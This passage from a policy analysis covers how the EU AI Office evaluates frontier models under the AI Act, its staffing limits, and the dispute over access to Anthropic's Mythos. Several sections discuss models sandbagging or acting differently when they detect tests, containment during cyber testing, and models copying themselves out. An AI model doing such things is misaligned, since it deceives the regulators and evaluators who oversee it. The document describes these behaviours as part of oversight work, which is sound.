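- Providers of high-risk systems in the office's remit must report serious incidents to it, and it must pass the information to the national authority concerned.
- The office is responsible for checking high-risk systems that need outside assessment before they go on sale. It must delegate the testing to notified bodies, which are approved testing organisations, and the providers pay them.

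Much of this work will arrive later, with the postponed high-risk rules, but some has already begun. The duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot applied from August 2026. A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent followed on 2 December, as Politis had reported. If an image generator on a large social network breaks that ban, the AI Office is responsible for the case.

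The Omnibus gives the office stronger investigative powers over these systems than it has over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. Articles 91 to 93, which govern investigations of models, contain no similar inspection power. The office could therefore inspect OpenAI's European premises in a case about ChatGPT, but apparently not in a case solely about the model behind it. The office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the rules for models are part of that Act, so evidence from a product case might also help in a model case. A provider would probably contest this.

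Sharing evidence with the Commission's Digital Services Act team is harder. Under the Omnibus's recitals, officials can use information from an AI Act case in a Digital Services Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. Two teams in the same department may therefore have to ask a platform separately for the same document.

The law eases the load somewhat by letting the AI Office recover the full cost of its work from companies that break the rules, ask national authorities to carry out inspections, and appoint outside experts. But recovering costs after a breach does not create permanent posts, and organising other people's work takes staff time. Christoph warned in May that the extra duties would worsen the office's shortage of resources. Most of these duties will probably fall to the regulation and compliance unit, since they concern finished products and legal procedure. However,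 a case about a chatbot that gives dangerous technical help would need the same specialists who assess the models.

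## What a compulsory evaluation of one frontier model requires

A thorough evaluation of one frontier model for a single risk would probably take the AI safety unit several hundred person-days. If the unit gave half its time to this work, it could finish about ten a year, or about three that each covered four systemic risks. These are estimates, because there is no public record of a completed case. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was still putting questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, while an open letter urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations.

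### Grounds, consultation and dialogue

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose AI model. If the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, the Office can check whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.

In a compliance case, the office therefore has to request documents, read them and be able to explain what they leave unsettled before it can evaluate the model. It can investigate systemic risks without taking these steps, but only in a model with systemic risk. Most frontier models probably qualify, so in an urgent case the office could skip the request for information.

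On either ground, the office must first consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, but does not need its consent. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, according to Uuk. An urgent case between those meetings would presumably need a written consultation or an extra meeting.

Before it demands access, the office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This could save weeks of work, because staff who know which tests the provider has run can concentrate on the gaps. The invitation to the dialogue also restarts the five-year period within which the European Commission can impose a fine, under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which set out the detailed procedure on 20 July.

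### The demand for access

Before August 2026 the Commission could only ask for access to a model, which became a problem with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It can now demand access through a decision that states the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines. The implementing regulation lists several kinds of access. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

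| Type of access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| API | Setting the model tasks and recording its answers |
| System state | Inspecting and changing the model's state while it works |
| Weights | Running the model on other hardware, retraining it and studying its internal activity |
| Source code and hosting infrastructure | Checking how the provider runs the model and which safeguards surround it |
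| Employee-level access | Using the versions and tools that the provider's own staff can use |

The decision can also set a minimum speed and capacity. Otherwise a provider could technically comply by offering a connection too slow for a large test.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the access provisions in the March draft disproportionate. It wanted the Commission to prefer API access and treat all model access as a last resort, because deeper access exposes trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since a leak of weights from the Commission or one of its contractors would be a security failure as well as a commercial loss.

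Some questions cannot be answered through an API alone. In 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's o3 model and warned that its testing set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. Uuk (2026) cites this test in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* and argues that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning.

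The final regulation keeps the full list but requires the access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Staff of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, have proposed a way to make such judgements. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises their three criteria:

- **Suitability:** the evaluation gives enough information about a specific risk.
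- **Necessity:** no less intrusive or demanding evaluation gives comparable information.
- **Balancing:** the value of the information justifies the burden.

On this reasoning, API access would often be enough to test whether a model can complete a task. If staff suspect the model is hiding its ability, an API test no longer gives comparable information, and the case for deeper access is much stronger. The staff wrote in a personal capacity, so their criteria do not bind the Commission.

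The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. A provider could use those logs to study the tests and adjust its model to pass them. CCIA Europe objected that providers need logs for the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires, and suggested controlled test environments instead. The final text limits the Commission's power to disable logs to what is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

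### Testing for cyberattack capability

Staff start by defining the harm they are testing for. For cyberattacks, they might ask whether the model would let someone with modest skills break into a company's network, or let an expert attack many more targets at once. They then set the threshold for a worrying result before they see any scores. If they set it afterwards, the provider could accuse them of fitting it to the result.

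The tasks have to represent the harm being evaluated. A short task can test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, while a long one requires the model to combine many steps in a simulated network. Public tests are a weak basis for a legal finding because their answers may have been in the model's training data, so some tasks must be new and secret. The tasks also have to be hard enough to distinguish between models.

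Staff then build the test environment, usually a closed network of virtual machines with tools for the model and a program that scores the outcome. They must confirm that a person can solve each task and that the model cannot score points by a shortcut. They must also keep the model inside the environment, which became more urgent after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

A low score may only mean that the testers used the model badly. To draw out its full ability, they try different instructions, tools, time limits and ways of splitting the work between several copies of the model. They also test it without its safeguards to see what it can do, and with them to see how much of that a user could reach. Uuk wanted the regulation to name both versions. The final text does not, but employee-level access should normally include a version without safeguards.

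Testers have to repeat each task because a model can fail once and succeed the next time. Even if it fails 30 times in a row, its true success rate could be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can retry easily. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92).

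Testing two versions of the model on 60 tasks, with ten attempts at each task, takes 1,200 runs. If a run lasts four hours and the provider's system allows 20 at once, the runs take ten days. If it allows only two at once, they take 100 days, which is why the power to set capacity requirements is useful.

Evaluators can interpret the model's scores by comparing them with people's scores on the same tasks. If three experts each attempted all 60 tasks and took four hours per task on average, they would need 720 hours, or 90 working days between them. An uplift study is more direct but more expensive. One group of people does the tasks with the model and another does them without it, and evaluators measure how much the model helped.

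Staff also have to check whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. They can disguise some tasks as ordinary work and compare the scores, or read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test. If they have access to the weights, they can also briefly retrain the model on similar tasks. A sudden jump in its score would suggest it had been holding back. None of these checks is conclusive, so a low score is still weaker evidence of what the model can do than a high one.

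### The finding and the provider's rights

The Act allows capable models but requires providers to assess and reduce their risks, so a high score is not in itself a breach. Staff have to compare the results with the provider's own reports and safeguards. If the unit easily found an ability that the provider's tests missed, the provider's evaluation probably fell short of the state of the art. If the ability is dangerous and the safeguards are weak, the results could support the "serious and substantiated concern" that the Commission needs before it can require mitigation.

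If the Commission opens proceedings for a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft, and can ask for more time. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence.

The provider also receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential information removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the provider can normally read the Commission's file without redactions, except for material such as internal Commission documents. The safety unit therefore has to keep records detailed enough for a hostile specialist to check, including the exact model version and the number of failed runs.

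After this disclosure, the Commission would be unwise to rely on the same secret tests when it next evaluates the provider, even though the provider's outside experts must keep what they read confidential.

The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. Uuk considered it arbitrary to limit this power to the period before proceedings. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act gives the Commission no such power over models and that an implementing regulation cannot create one. The Commission kept the provision, so the first provider to receive such an order would probably make the same argument in court.

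The Commission generally has five years after the conduct ends to fine a provider, and interruptions can extend this to ten. The regulation does not set a length for the evaluation, although Uuk had asked for longer periods for models with systemic risk. The pace will depend mostly on how many qualified people are available.

### What comparable work has cost

Few evaluation costs have been published. Contracts Finder (2024), a British government register, lists a £293,151 contract (about €340,000) for work at what is now Britain's AI Security Institute. It covered cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice over 12 weeks from 1 February 2024. Only one supplier could do the work, according to a Find a Tender notice for what appears to be the same contract. The institute signed another contract for outside help in July 2025 (Find a Tender, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber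 and Autonomous Capabilities*).

At an assumed £1,000 to £1,500 a day, the 2024 contract would have bought about 200 to 290 days of specialist work. It may have covered more than one model, and its price excludes the institute's own staff time. Models have improved greatly since then, so both the tasks and the comparison with experts are more demanding. The contract is therefore only a rough guide to what one cyber evaluation costs now.

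### How many evaluations 38 people could carry out

The breakdown below is an illustrative estimate for an in-depth evaluation of one model's cyber capability. It excludes the time of outside experts who attempt the tasks.

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Grounds, dialogue and access decision | 40 |
| Risk definition, threshold and choice of tasks | 60 |
| Building and checking the environment | 100 |
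| Drawing out the model's full ability | 60 |
| Running the tests and reading the records | 60 |
| Organising the comparison with experts | 30 |
| Checking for deliberate underperformance | 20 |
| Report and replies to the provider | 30 |
| **Total** | **400** |

The total is higher than the British range because the unit has to run a legal procedure and defend its results. A narrow check that reused existing tests might take 150 days. An evaluation of four risks might take 1,200 days, less than four times the 400 for one risk, because the access decision and some of the technical set-up would serve all four.

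At 210 working days a year, 38 people provide 7,980 person-days. Compliance dialogues, incident reports and the unit's other duties take some of that time. The table shows how many evaluations of each kind the unit could complete with different shares of those person-days.

| Share of time for evaluations | Person-days | Narrow check (150 days) | One risk in depth (400 days) | Four risks in depth (1,200 days) |
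|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,980 | 53 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Half | 3,990 | 27 | 10 | 3.3 |
| A quarter | 1,995 | 13 | 5 | 1.7 |

Half is probably optimistic. Even half would not be enough for a narrow check of every new frontier model if five leading providers together released one every ten days, or about 36 a year. But the Act does not require the Commission to test every model. A few convincing evaluations a year might be enough to make providers take their own testing seriously, especially if they could not predict which models the unit would choose.

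The real limit is lower because staff are not interchangeable. If eight people in the unit can build and run advanced cyber tests and each spends half the year on them, they would provide 840 days, enough for two in-depth evaluations. Three specialists in biological risk, also spending half the year on testing, would provide 315 days, which is not enough for one.

Six people working full-time would need about 13 weeks to complete 400 person-days of work. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about two new leading models in that time.

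### How far automated testing changes the sum

AI agents can now do much of the technical work, such as writing test environments, trying different set-ups and sorting through thousands of records. In the breakdown above, building the environment, drawing out the model's ability and running the tests take 220 of the 400 days. If automation cut these by 70%, an evaluation would take 246 days, and the unit could complete 16 a year instead of ten using half its time. If automation eliminated them, each evaluation would still take 180 days, and the unit could complete 22 a year in the same time.

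The remaining work is mostly legal procedure, judgement about risk and dealing with the provider. Agents can help with drafting, but officials have to decide what to allege and be able to defend it. Automated testing would also raise a question of independence, because the most capable agents come from the companies under supervision. The Commission would need to make sure that secret tests did not reach those companies and that agents did not favour their own developers' models.

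Stronger models may also reduce the savings from automation. As models complete longer tasks, each run takes longer, human comparisons cost more, and deliberate underperformance becomes a more serious possibility. Automation probably makes narrow checks much cheaper, but it saves less on a contested evaluation that could end in court.

### The Scientific Panel and the lead scientific adviser

The Scientific Panel could supply expertise that the unit lacks. According to the European Commission, the Panel's 60 members cover fields including capability evaluation, cyberattacks, providers' own security and the measurement of computing power. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and people who run evaluation organisations, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Panel.

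Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts during the year before its own powers began. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission announced the members only on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so the Panel existed for only the last two months of that period. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself.

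The Panel's main formal tool is a qualified alert, which needs at least 31 of the 60 votes. The Panel can send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act once the alert is complete, so a request for more information delays the deadline. If the office decides to act, the Panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission.

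The Panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if at least a third of the Panel's members agree, but the office can refuse. This lets the Panel investigate a suspicion to some extent before it sends an alert, but it depends on the office's staff to prepare the request.

Panel members can carry out evaluations themselves, and the Commission can appoint them without a new selection procedure. CCIA Europe objected that an expert who helps to raise an alarm about a model should not then evaluate it. That could happen, although the 2025 regulation requires the Commission to take an expert off an assigned Panel task if the evaluation could compromise their impartiality on that task. The Commission will need to take the same care when an expert's Panel work could compromise their impartiality as an evaluator.

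The Panel cannot replace permanent staff. Most members work at universities. They are paid for tasks the AI Office requests, but apparently not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. If each member gave ten days a year, the Panel would add 600 days, less than three full-time staff would work. The AI Office would also spend time supporting the Panel, because it runs the secretariat with the Joint Research Centre and has to manage conflicts of interest.

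Alessandro Abate, the new lead scientific adviser, will support the AI Office's model testing and its innovation work. Kroet reported in May 2025 that the Commission wanted a European for the post, after a dispute in 2023 over its choice of an American as chief economist. Abate, an Italian, is Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford and studies systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. That background should help in judging how much a test result proves, but it is less closely related to the practical work of testing language models.

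Abate also appears on the Commission's list of Panel members, last updated on 5 November. If he holds both roles, one of the Panel's 60 independent experts also advises the office from within.

### Contractors and the Joint Research Centre

The Commission planned from the start to buy in some of the technical work. In 2025 it put out a tender worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender had six lots:

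1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks;
2. cyberattacks;
3. loss of control;
4. harmful manipulation;
5. sociotechnical risks, meaning risks that arise from how people and institutions use AI;
6. software and methods for testing models that act as agents.

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice describes similar tasks for the five risk lots. Contractors run workshops to produce risk models and thresholds, build tests that only the Commission can use, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and reporting template, brief the office on new developments, and carry out complex evaluations on request, including uplift studies. Contractors could therefore do much of the preparation in the 400-day estimate.

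FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the CBRN lot for three years. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. SaferAI is therefore both a contractor to the AI Office and one of the groups that publicly urged the Commission to use its powers. FAR.AI will also help with adversarial testing on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped prepare the Code of Practice, says it is working on sociotechnical risks.

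Spread evenly over six lots and three years, the budget comes to about €500,000 per lot per year. Britain's 12-week cyber contract cost about two-thirds of that. The budget can pay for reusable tests and a few specialised studies, but not for a large team that tests every new model.

The Joint Research Centre is part of the Commission, which makes it easier to share confidential material. Its staff have worked with the safety unit on evaluation methods, and two of them wrote the *Science* paper with nine people from the AI Office. The centre could probably take on more of the research behind tests, but the AI Office would still have to run the case.

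### What has to stay in-house

The AI Office can delegate test design, expert comparisons and even the evaluation itself, but it should itself decide what to investigate and what the results mean for the provider's legal duties. Its staff also have to be able to spot a contractor's bad test and answer the provider's objections, or the unit might have many tests but be unable to defend the results.

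Secret tests and access to model weights also need tight control. The regulation requires outside experts to protect confidential information, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. Providers can object to an expert they consider unqualified or biased. Checking experts and answering objections takes staff time, which offsets some of the work that contractors save.

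The larger difficulty is the shortage of qualified evaluators to hire. Christoph considers the pool even thinner than the unit, and the contracts support his view. Britain found only one possible supplier in 2024, and SecureBio (2026) already had a contract to develop similar biological tests for the US government. Several governments may therefore want the same specialists after the same alarming release.

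Strict independence rules would shrink the pool further, because many of the best evaluators have worked for AI companies as employees or contractors. The Commission must consider such ties from at least the previous 12 months, but they do not automatically disqualify an expert. Uuk proposed ignoring past ties until August 2028, when the field should be larger, but banning current ties and barring evaluators from joining a provider for 12 months after an evaluation. The final regulation has no such ban on later employment, so an expert could evaluate a company's model and then take a job there.

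CCIA Europe also objected to letting one expert evaluate competing companies, because trade secrets could leak from one company to another. With five leading providers, a strict ban on sharing experts would require five separate outside teams for each risk.

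## Claude Mythos and the problem of access before August 2026

None of this testing can begin until the Commission has access to the model. In spring 2026 it spent about two months seeking access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, but had no legal power to require it. As far as is publicly known, the cybersecurity agency ENISA was the first EU body to test a Mythos model, in September.

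### The requests and the offer

In early April Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. It held back a general release and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. *European regulators sidelined on Anthropic superhacking model* (Haeck and Clark, 2026) reported that the 12 closest partners were all headquartered in the United States and that Anthropic did not name another 40 organisations with access. Of eight national cyber agencies in Europe that the reporters spoke to, only Germany's BSI had discussed the model with Anthropic, and the BSI had not tested it.

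The AI Office was already talking to Anthropic because the company had signed the Code of Practice. On 17 April, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the talks included cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). He also said the Commission had "received certain information" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*).

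On 6 May, the AI Office still had only information about Mythos. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee that day that the talks had not led to access. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes her as saying that "our analysis of the model" had found significant capabilities. That analysis presumably relied on Anthropic's documents and other people's tests. Britain's AI Security Institute had published its test results within six days of the announcement. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* reports that Mythos completed an average of 22 steps in the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 16 for the next best model.

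Anthropic did not attend the hearing, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Some MEPs took this as a refusal, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. By 11 May the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with the company, Regnier said. Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May, and the following weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

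The reports use "access" for several different requests. The AI Office needed access to judge whether Anthropic had dealt with the model's risks. European companies wanted it to find flaws in their own software, and TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* describes the San Francisco trip as lobbying on their behalf. In May, 30 MEPs had asked for ENISA to get access. Anthropic's offer met that request but gave the AI Office nothing directly.

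Anthropic said it limited access for security reasons, repeatedly citing the model's ability to find vulnerabilities and the potential for misuse, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. This explains why the group with access was small, but not why it included dozens of organisations and apparently no EU authority. Part of the reason seems to be that the US government opposed wider access, as *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported. Particle News' *EU escalates push for access to Anthropic's cyber-capable Mythos*, which is weaker evidence because it is an aggregator's summary, adds that Anthropic told EU officials it would have to consult the US administration before sharing the model with other governments.

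Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in April that he wanted allied governments to use the technology. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) reported the offer, but the company declined to comment on the EU talks, so its side of the negotiation is known mostly from others' accounts. The Commission credited its "strong bilateral co-operation" with the company.

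### From the offer to the first tests

ENISA then waited more than three months. Dubois and Murgia reported that the two sides still had to agree on conditions, including how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's systems while ENISA used the model. This is difficult because a model that searches an organisation's software for flaws has to read that software, and the provider may be able to see what the model finds. The EU also had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

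In June the US government intervened again and ordered Mythos offline, along with Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public (CEPS, *Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, 2026). The restrictions shut out foreign nationals, including EU customers, and Washington had lifted them by early July (The Record, *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*). CEPS, a think tank, already counted ENISA among the organisations with access, but when it wrote, ENISA had only an offer.

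On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, a successor to the Preview that selected partners had received three months earlier (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). ENISA did not get the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards were active in the version ENISA received.

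The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents this as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work and cites Article 55 as the source of the power to examine models. The citation is wrong, because that power comes from Article 92. The claim that this shows the Act at work is also doubtful, because Regnier attributed the result to "constructive collaboration" and the Commission has not said that it made a formal demand. The new powers may have encouraged Anthropic to finish the negotiation, but so may pressure from the MEPs or the completion of the security arrangements.

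### What ENISA can do for the AI Office

ENISA does not enforce the rules for GPAI models. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026, distinguishes tests for cyber resilience from evaluations under the AI Act. The tests establish whether a model is suited to a security task, such as scanning software for flaws, while the evaluations examine its risks and safeguards. According to the plan, the two require "different skills and resources".

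ENISA's results could still be useful to the AI safety unit. A model that is good at finding flaws for a defender can usually find them for an attacker too, so the results would be evidence of dangerous capability. They would be much weaker evidence of whether an attacker could get past the safeguards. The terms of ENISA's access might also limit what it can share with the unit. The September reports name ENISA, not the AI safety unit, as the body testing Mythos 5.

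The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its external evaluators had "struggled" to get access to Mythos and some other frontier models. It did not name the other models or the evaluators.

### Whether Mythos was on the EU market

Laura Caroli, who advised on the drafting of the AI Act, told Haeck and Clark that the EU was "sidelined" because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. If she is right, the Commission would have had the same problem after 2 August, because most duties for GPAI models apply only once a model is placed on the market.

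But the legal test does not require a general release. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission (2025) gives examples in its guidelines on GPAI models, including offering the model through an API, offering it through a cloud service and copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. None of these depends on the number of customers, so one European company using Mythos through an API could be enough.

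Whether the model had reached the EU market depends on who used it and where. In April the named partners were American, though some may have let engineers in their European offices use it. In early June Anthropic extended access to another 150 companies in 15 countries, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*. If any of those companies used it in the EU, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the model had never reached the market. Outsiders cannot check this without a public list of the companies.

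Under the guidelines, a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the EU can stay outside the rules by clearly excluding the model's distribution and use on the EU market. If that company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the company counts as the model's provider. CMS thought it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that was blocked in the EU but used to attack systems there. It also thought Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for testing before release.

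Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, takes a broader view of the Commission's reach, arguing that the Act applies from the first stage of training if a developer plans to sell the model in the EU. Under the guidelines, providers should work out before a large training run whether they must notify the Commission, which partly supports his argument. But a notification only alerts the AI Office that a model is coming, and Farrell's argument depends on the developer planning to sell the model in the EU. Anthropic said in late May that it would soon offer "Mythos-class models" to all customers, but that did not commit it to selling the Preview itself.

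The law is even less certain for models that only their developer uses. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) uses the same recital to argue that the Act reaches most internal frontier models, because developers nearly always build them into a system before using them.

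The main counter-argument is that the Act's article on scope mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems and only market placement for GPAI models. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot extend it. A developer could also argue that a system used only by its staff in California is not in service in the EU. Apollo Research finds the first objection unpersuasive but accepts that the question is open. Apollo's case is strongest where a developer's European staff use the system or its output.

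### What the August powers would have changed

In her reply to Parliament, Virkkunen wrote that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory" (Pisonero Hernández). This is accurate for a model within the Act's scope, once the Commission has taken a formal decision, but it does not settle whether Mythos Preview was such a model. Regnier was similarly confident in May that the Commission would get access after August "if needed".

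If Anthropic had announced the Preview in September instead of April, the Commission could have demanded access and threatened a fine. Anthropic could have replied that the model was not on the EU market, and the courts might have taken years to decide. But Anthropic would also have had good reasons to cooperate, because it sells other models in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice. The Commission's powers would probably have shortened the negotiation, even if the legal question had stayed open.

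The Commission's position was stronger for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, selling Fable 5 in Europe places that model on the market. The Commission could then reasonably ask to test the model without the added safeguards, and the dispute would be about which version the evaluators needed.

A US export ban is harder to overcome. Anthropic might have broken American law if it had given the model to officials in Brussels during the June restrictions, though refusing them after August might have broken EU law. A company obeying its own government would have a serious defence against a fine. The Commission could still order the model off the EU market, but that would not help it find out what the model can do.

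### The blueprint for structured access

The Commission responded in its July action plan with a "European Blueprint for structured access", which it is drafting with ENISA. The blueprint will set criteria for giving European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. It should cover EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers, and explain how to identify those eligible. It should also include security requirements and a way for providers to give early notice of restricted releases like Project Glasswing.

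The blueprint would have addressed some of what went wrong with Mythos. If ENISA had already met an agreed security standard, it might have started testing soon after the June offer. The plan also calls for contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws access, and the Commission will explore buying access jointly with member states.

However, the blueprint is guidance and creates no new obligations for providers, so Brussels would still be "reduced to negotiating access with the US", as Kroet put it. The blueprint also concerns the use of models for cybersecurity, so it would not by itself get the AI safety unit a model to evaluate. The Commission promised the document for the last quarter of 2026 and does not appear to have published it by early December.

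### Whether a stronger team would have got access sooner

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos before Anthropic released it to partners, which is the best evidence that reputation matters. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks or bureaucratic delay. He called the AI Office an "unknown quantity" by comparison. Some of the office's officials reportedly thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis.

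But Britain's was the only government outside the United States known to have access by 1 June, according to Dubois and Murgia. Only one institute is therefore known to have succeeded, and other cases do not fit the theory well.

| Body | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Mythos Preview | Tested before its release to partners in April |
| BSI (Germany) | Mythos Preview | In talks before the announcement, no test by 13 April |
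| AI Office | Mythos Preview | In talks, no access by 6 May |
| AI Office | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Offered by OpenAI in May |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | Testing by 10 September, after an offer of Mythos access around 31 May |
| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | Access within about a week of release in September |

The BSI, an established technical agency, was in early contact with Anthropic but still did not get to test Mythos. The AI Office was no larger or better known when OpenAI offered it a comparable model. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look more helpful than its rival, and Washington apparently did not raise the same objections to its model. These differences between the companies explain the two outcomes better than the size of the office does.

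The British institute also cannot fine anyone, and neither can ENISA under the rules for GPAI models. A company may be more willing to show a dangerous model to a tester than to the authority that could use the results against it. If so, more staff would not remove the AI Office's disadvantage, though a record of careful work might reduce it. The office could also learn from other institutes' results, and the July plan commits it to joining an evaluation network that the British institute coordinates.

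A stronger technical team would probably have helped most after the offer in June, when the EU still had to arrange secure access. In April and May, the main obstacles seem to have been Anthropic's choice of partners and the US government's opposition, and 30 more evaluators in Brussels would have had little influence on either.

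## The information requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent written questions to more than 30 AI companies. A request for information doesn't require access to the model, secret tests or outside experts, so it was a natural first step for an office with few staff. By early December the Commission had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but as far as is publicly known it had not started an evaluation, opened formal proceedings or fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose AI models.

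### The date and the recipients

The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a 2 December article by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers. It is consistent with an interview published on Wednesday 26 August, in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

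The Commission publicly confirmed the August requests on 1 September, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported. The requests that some articles date to October are later ones about the break-ins by AI agents.

The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

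Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models received requests. Others did not, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them in the preceding months. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Both accounts can be true if only some of those providers received the extra questions, but outsiders cannot tell which leading companies had to answer them.

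### What the Commission asked

The questions on safety and security covered four topics, according to Virkkunen:

- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

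Stealing a model means copying its weights, and a recall would not reach the copy, just as it would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model. When Virkkunen mentioned theft by an AI, she presumably meant a model copying itself, or another model, to a computer outside the developer's control.

All four topics concern general practices that affect every systemic risk, rather than one particular danger such as biological weapons. That makes sense for a first questionnaire. The full text may go further, since Article 55 also requires providers to test their models and assess the risks.

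The Commission sent the other set of questions, about how companies comply with EU copyright rules, to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had previously reported that many developers had published few or no details about their data.

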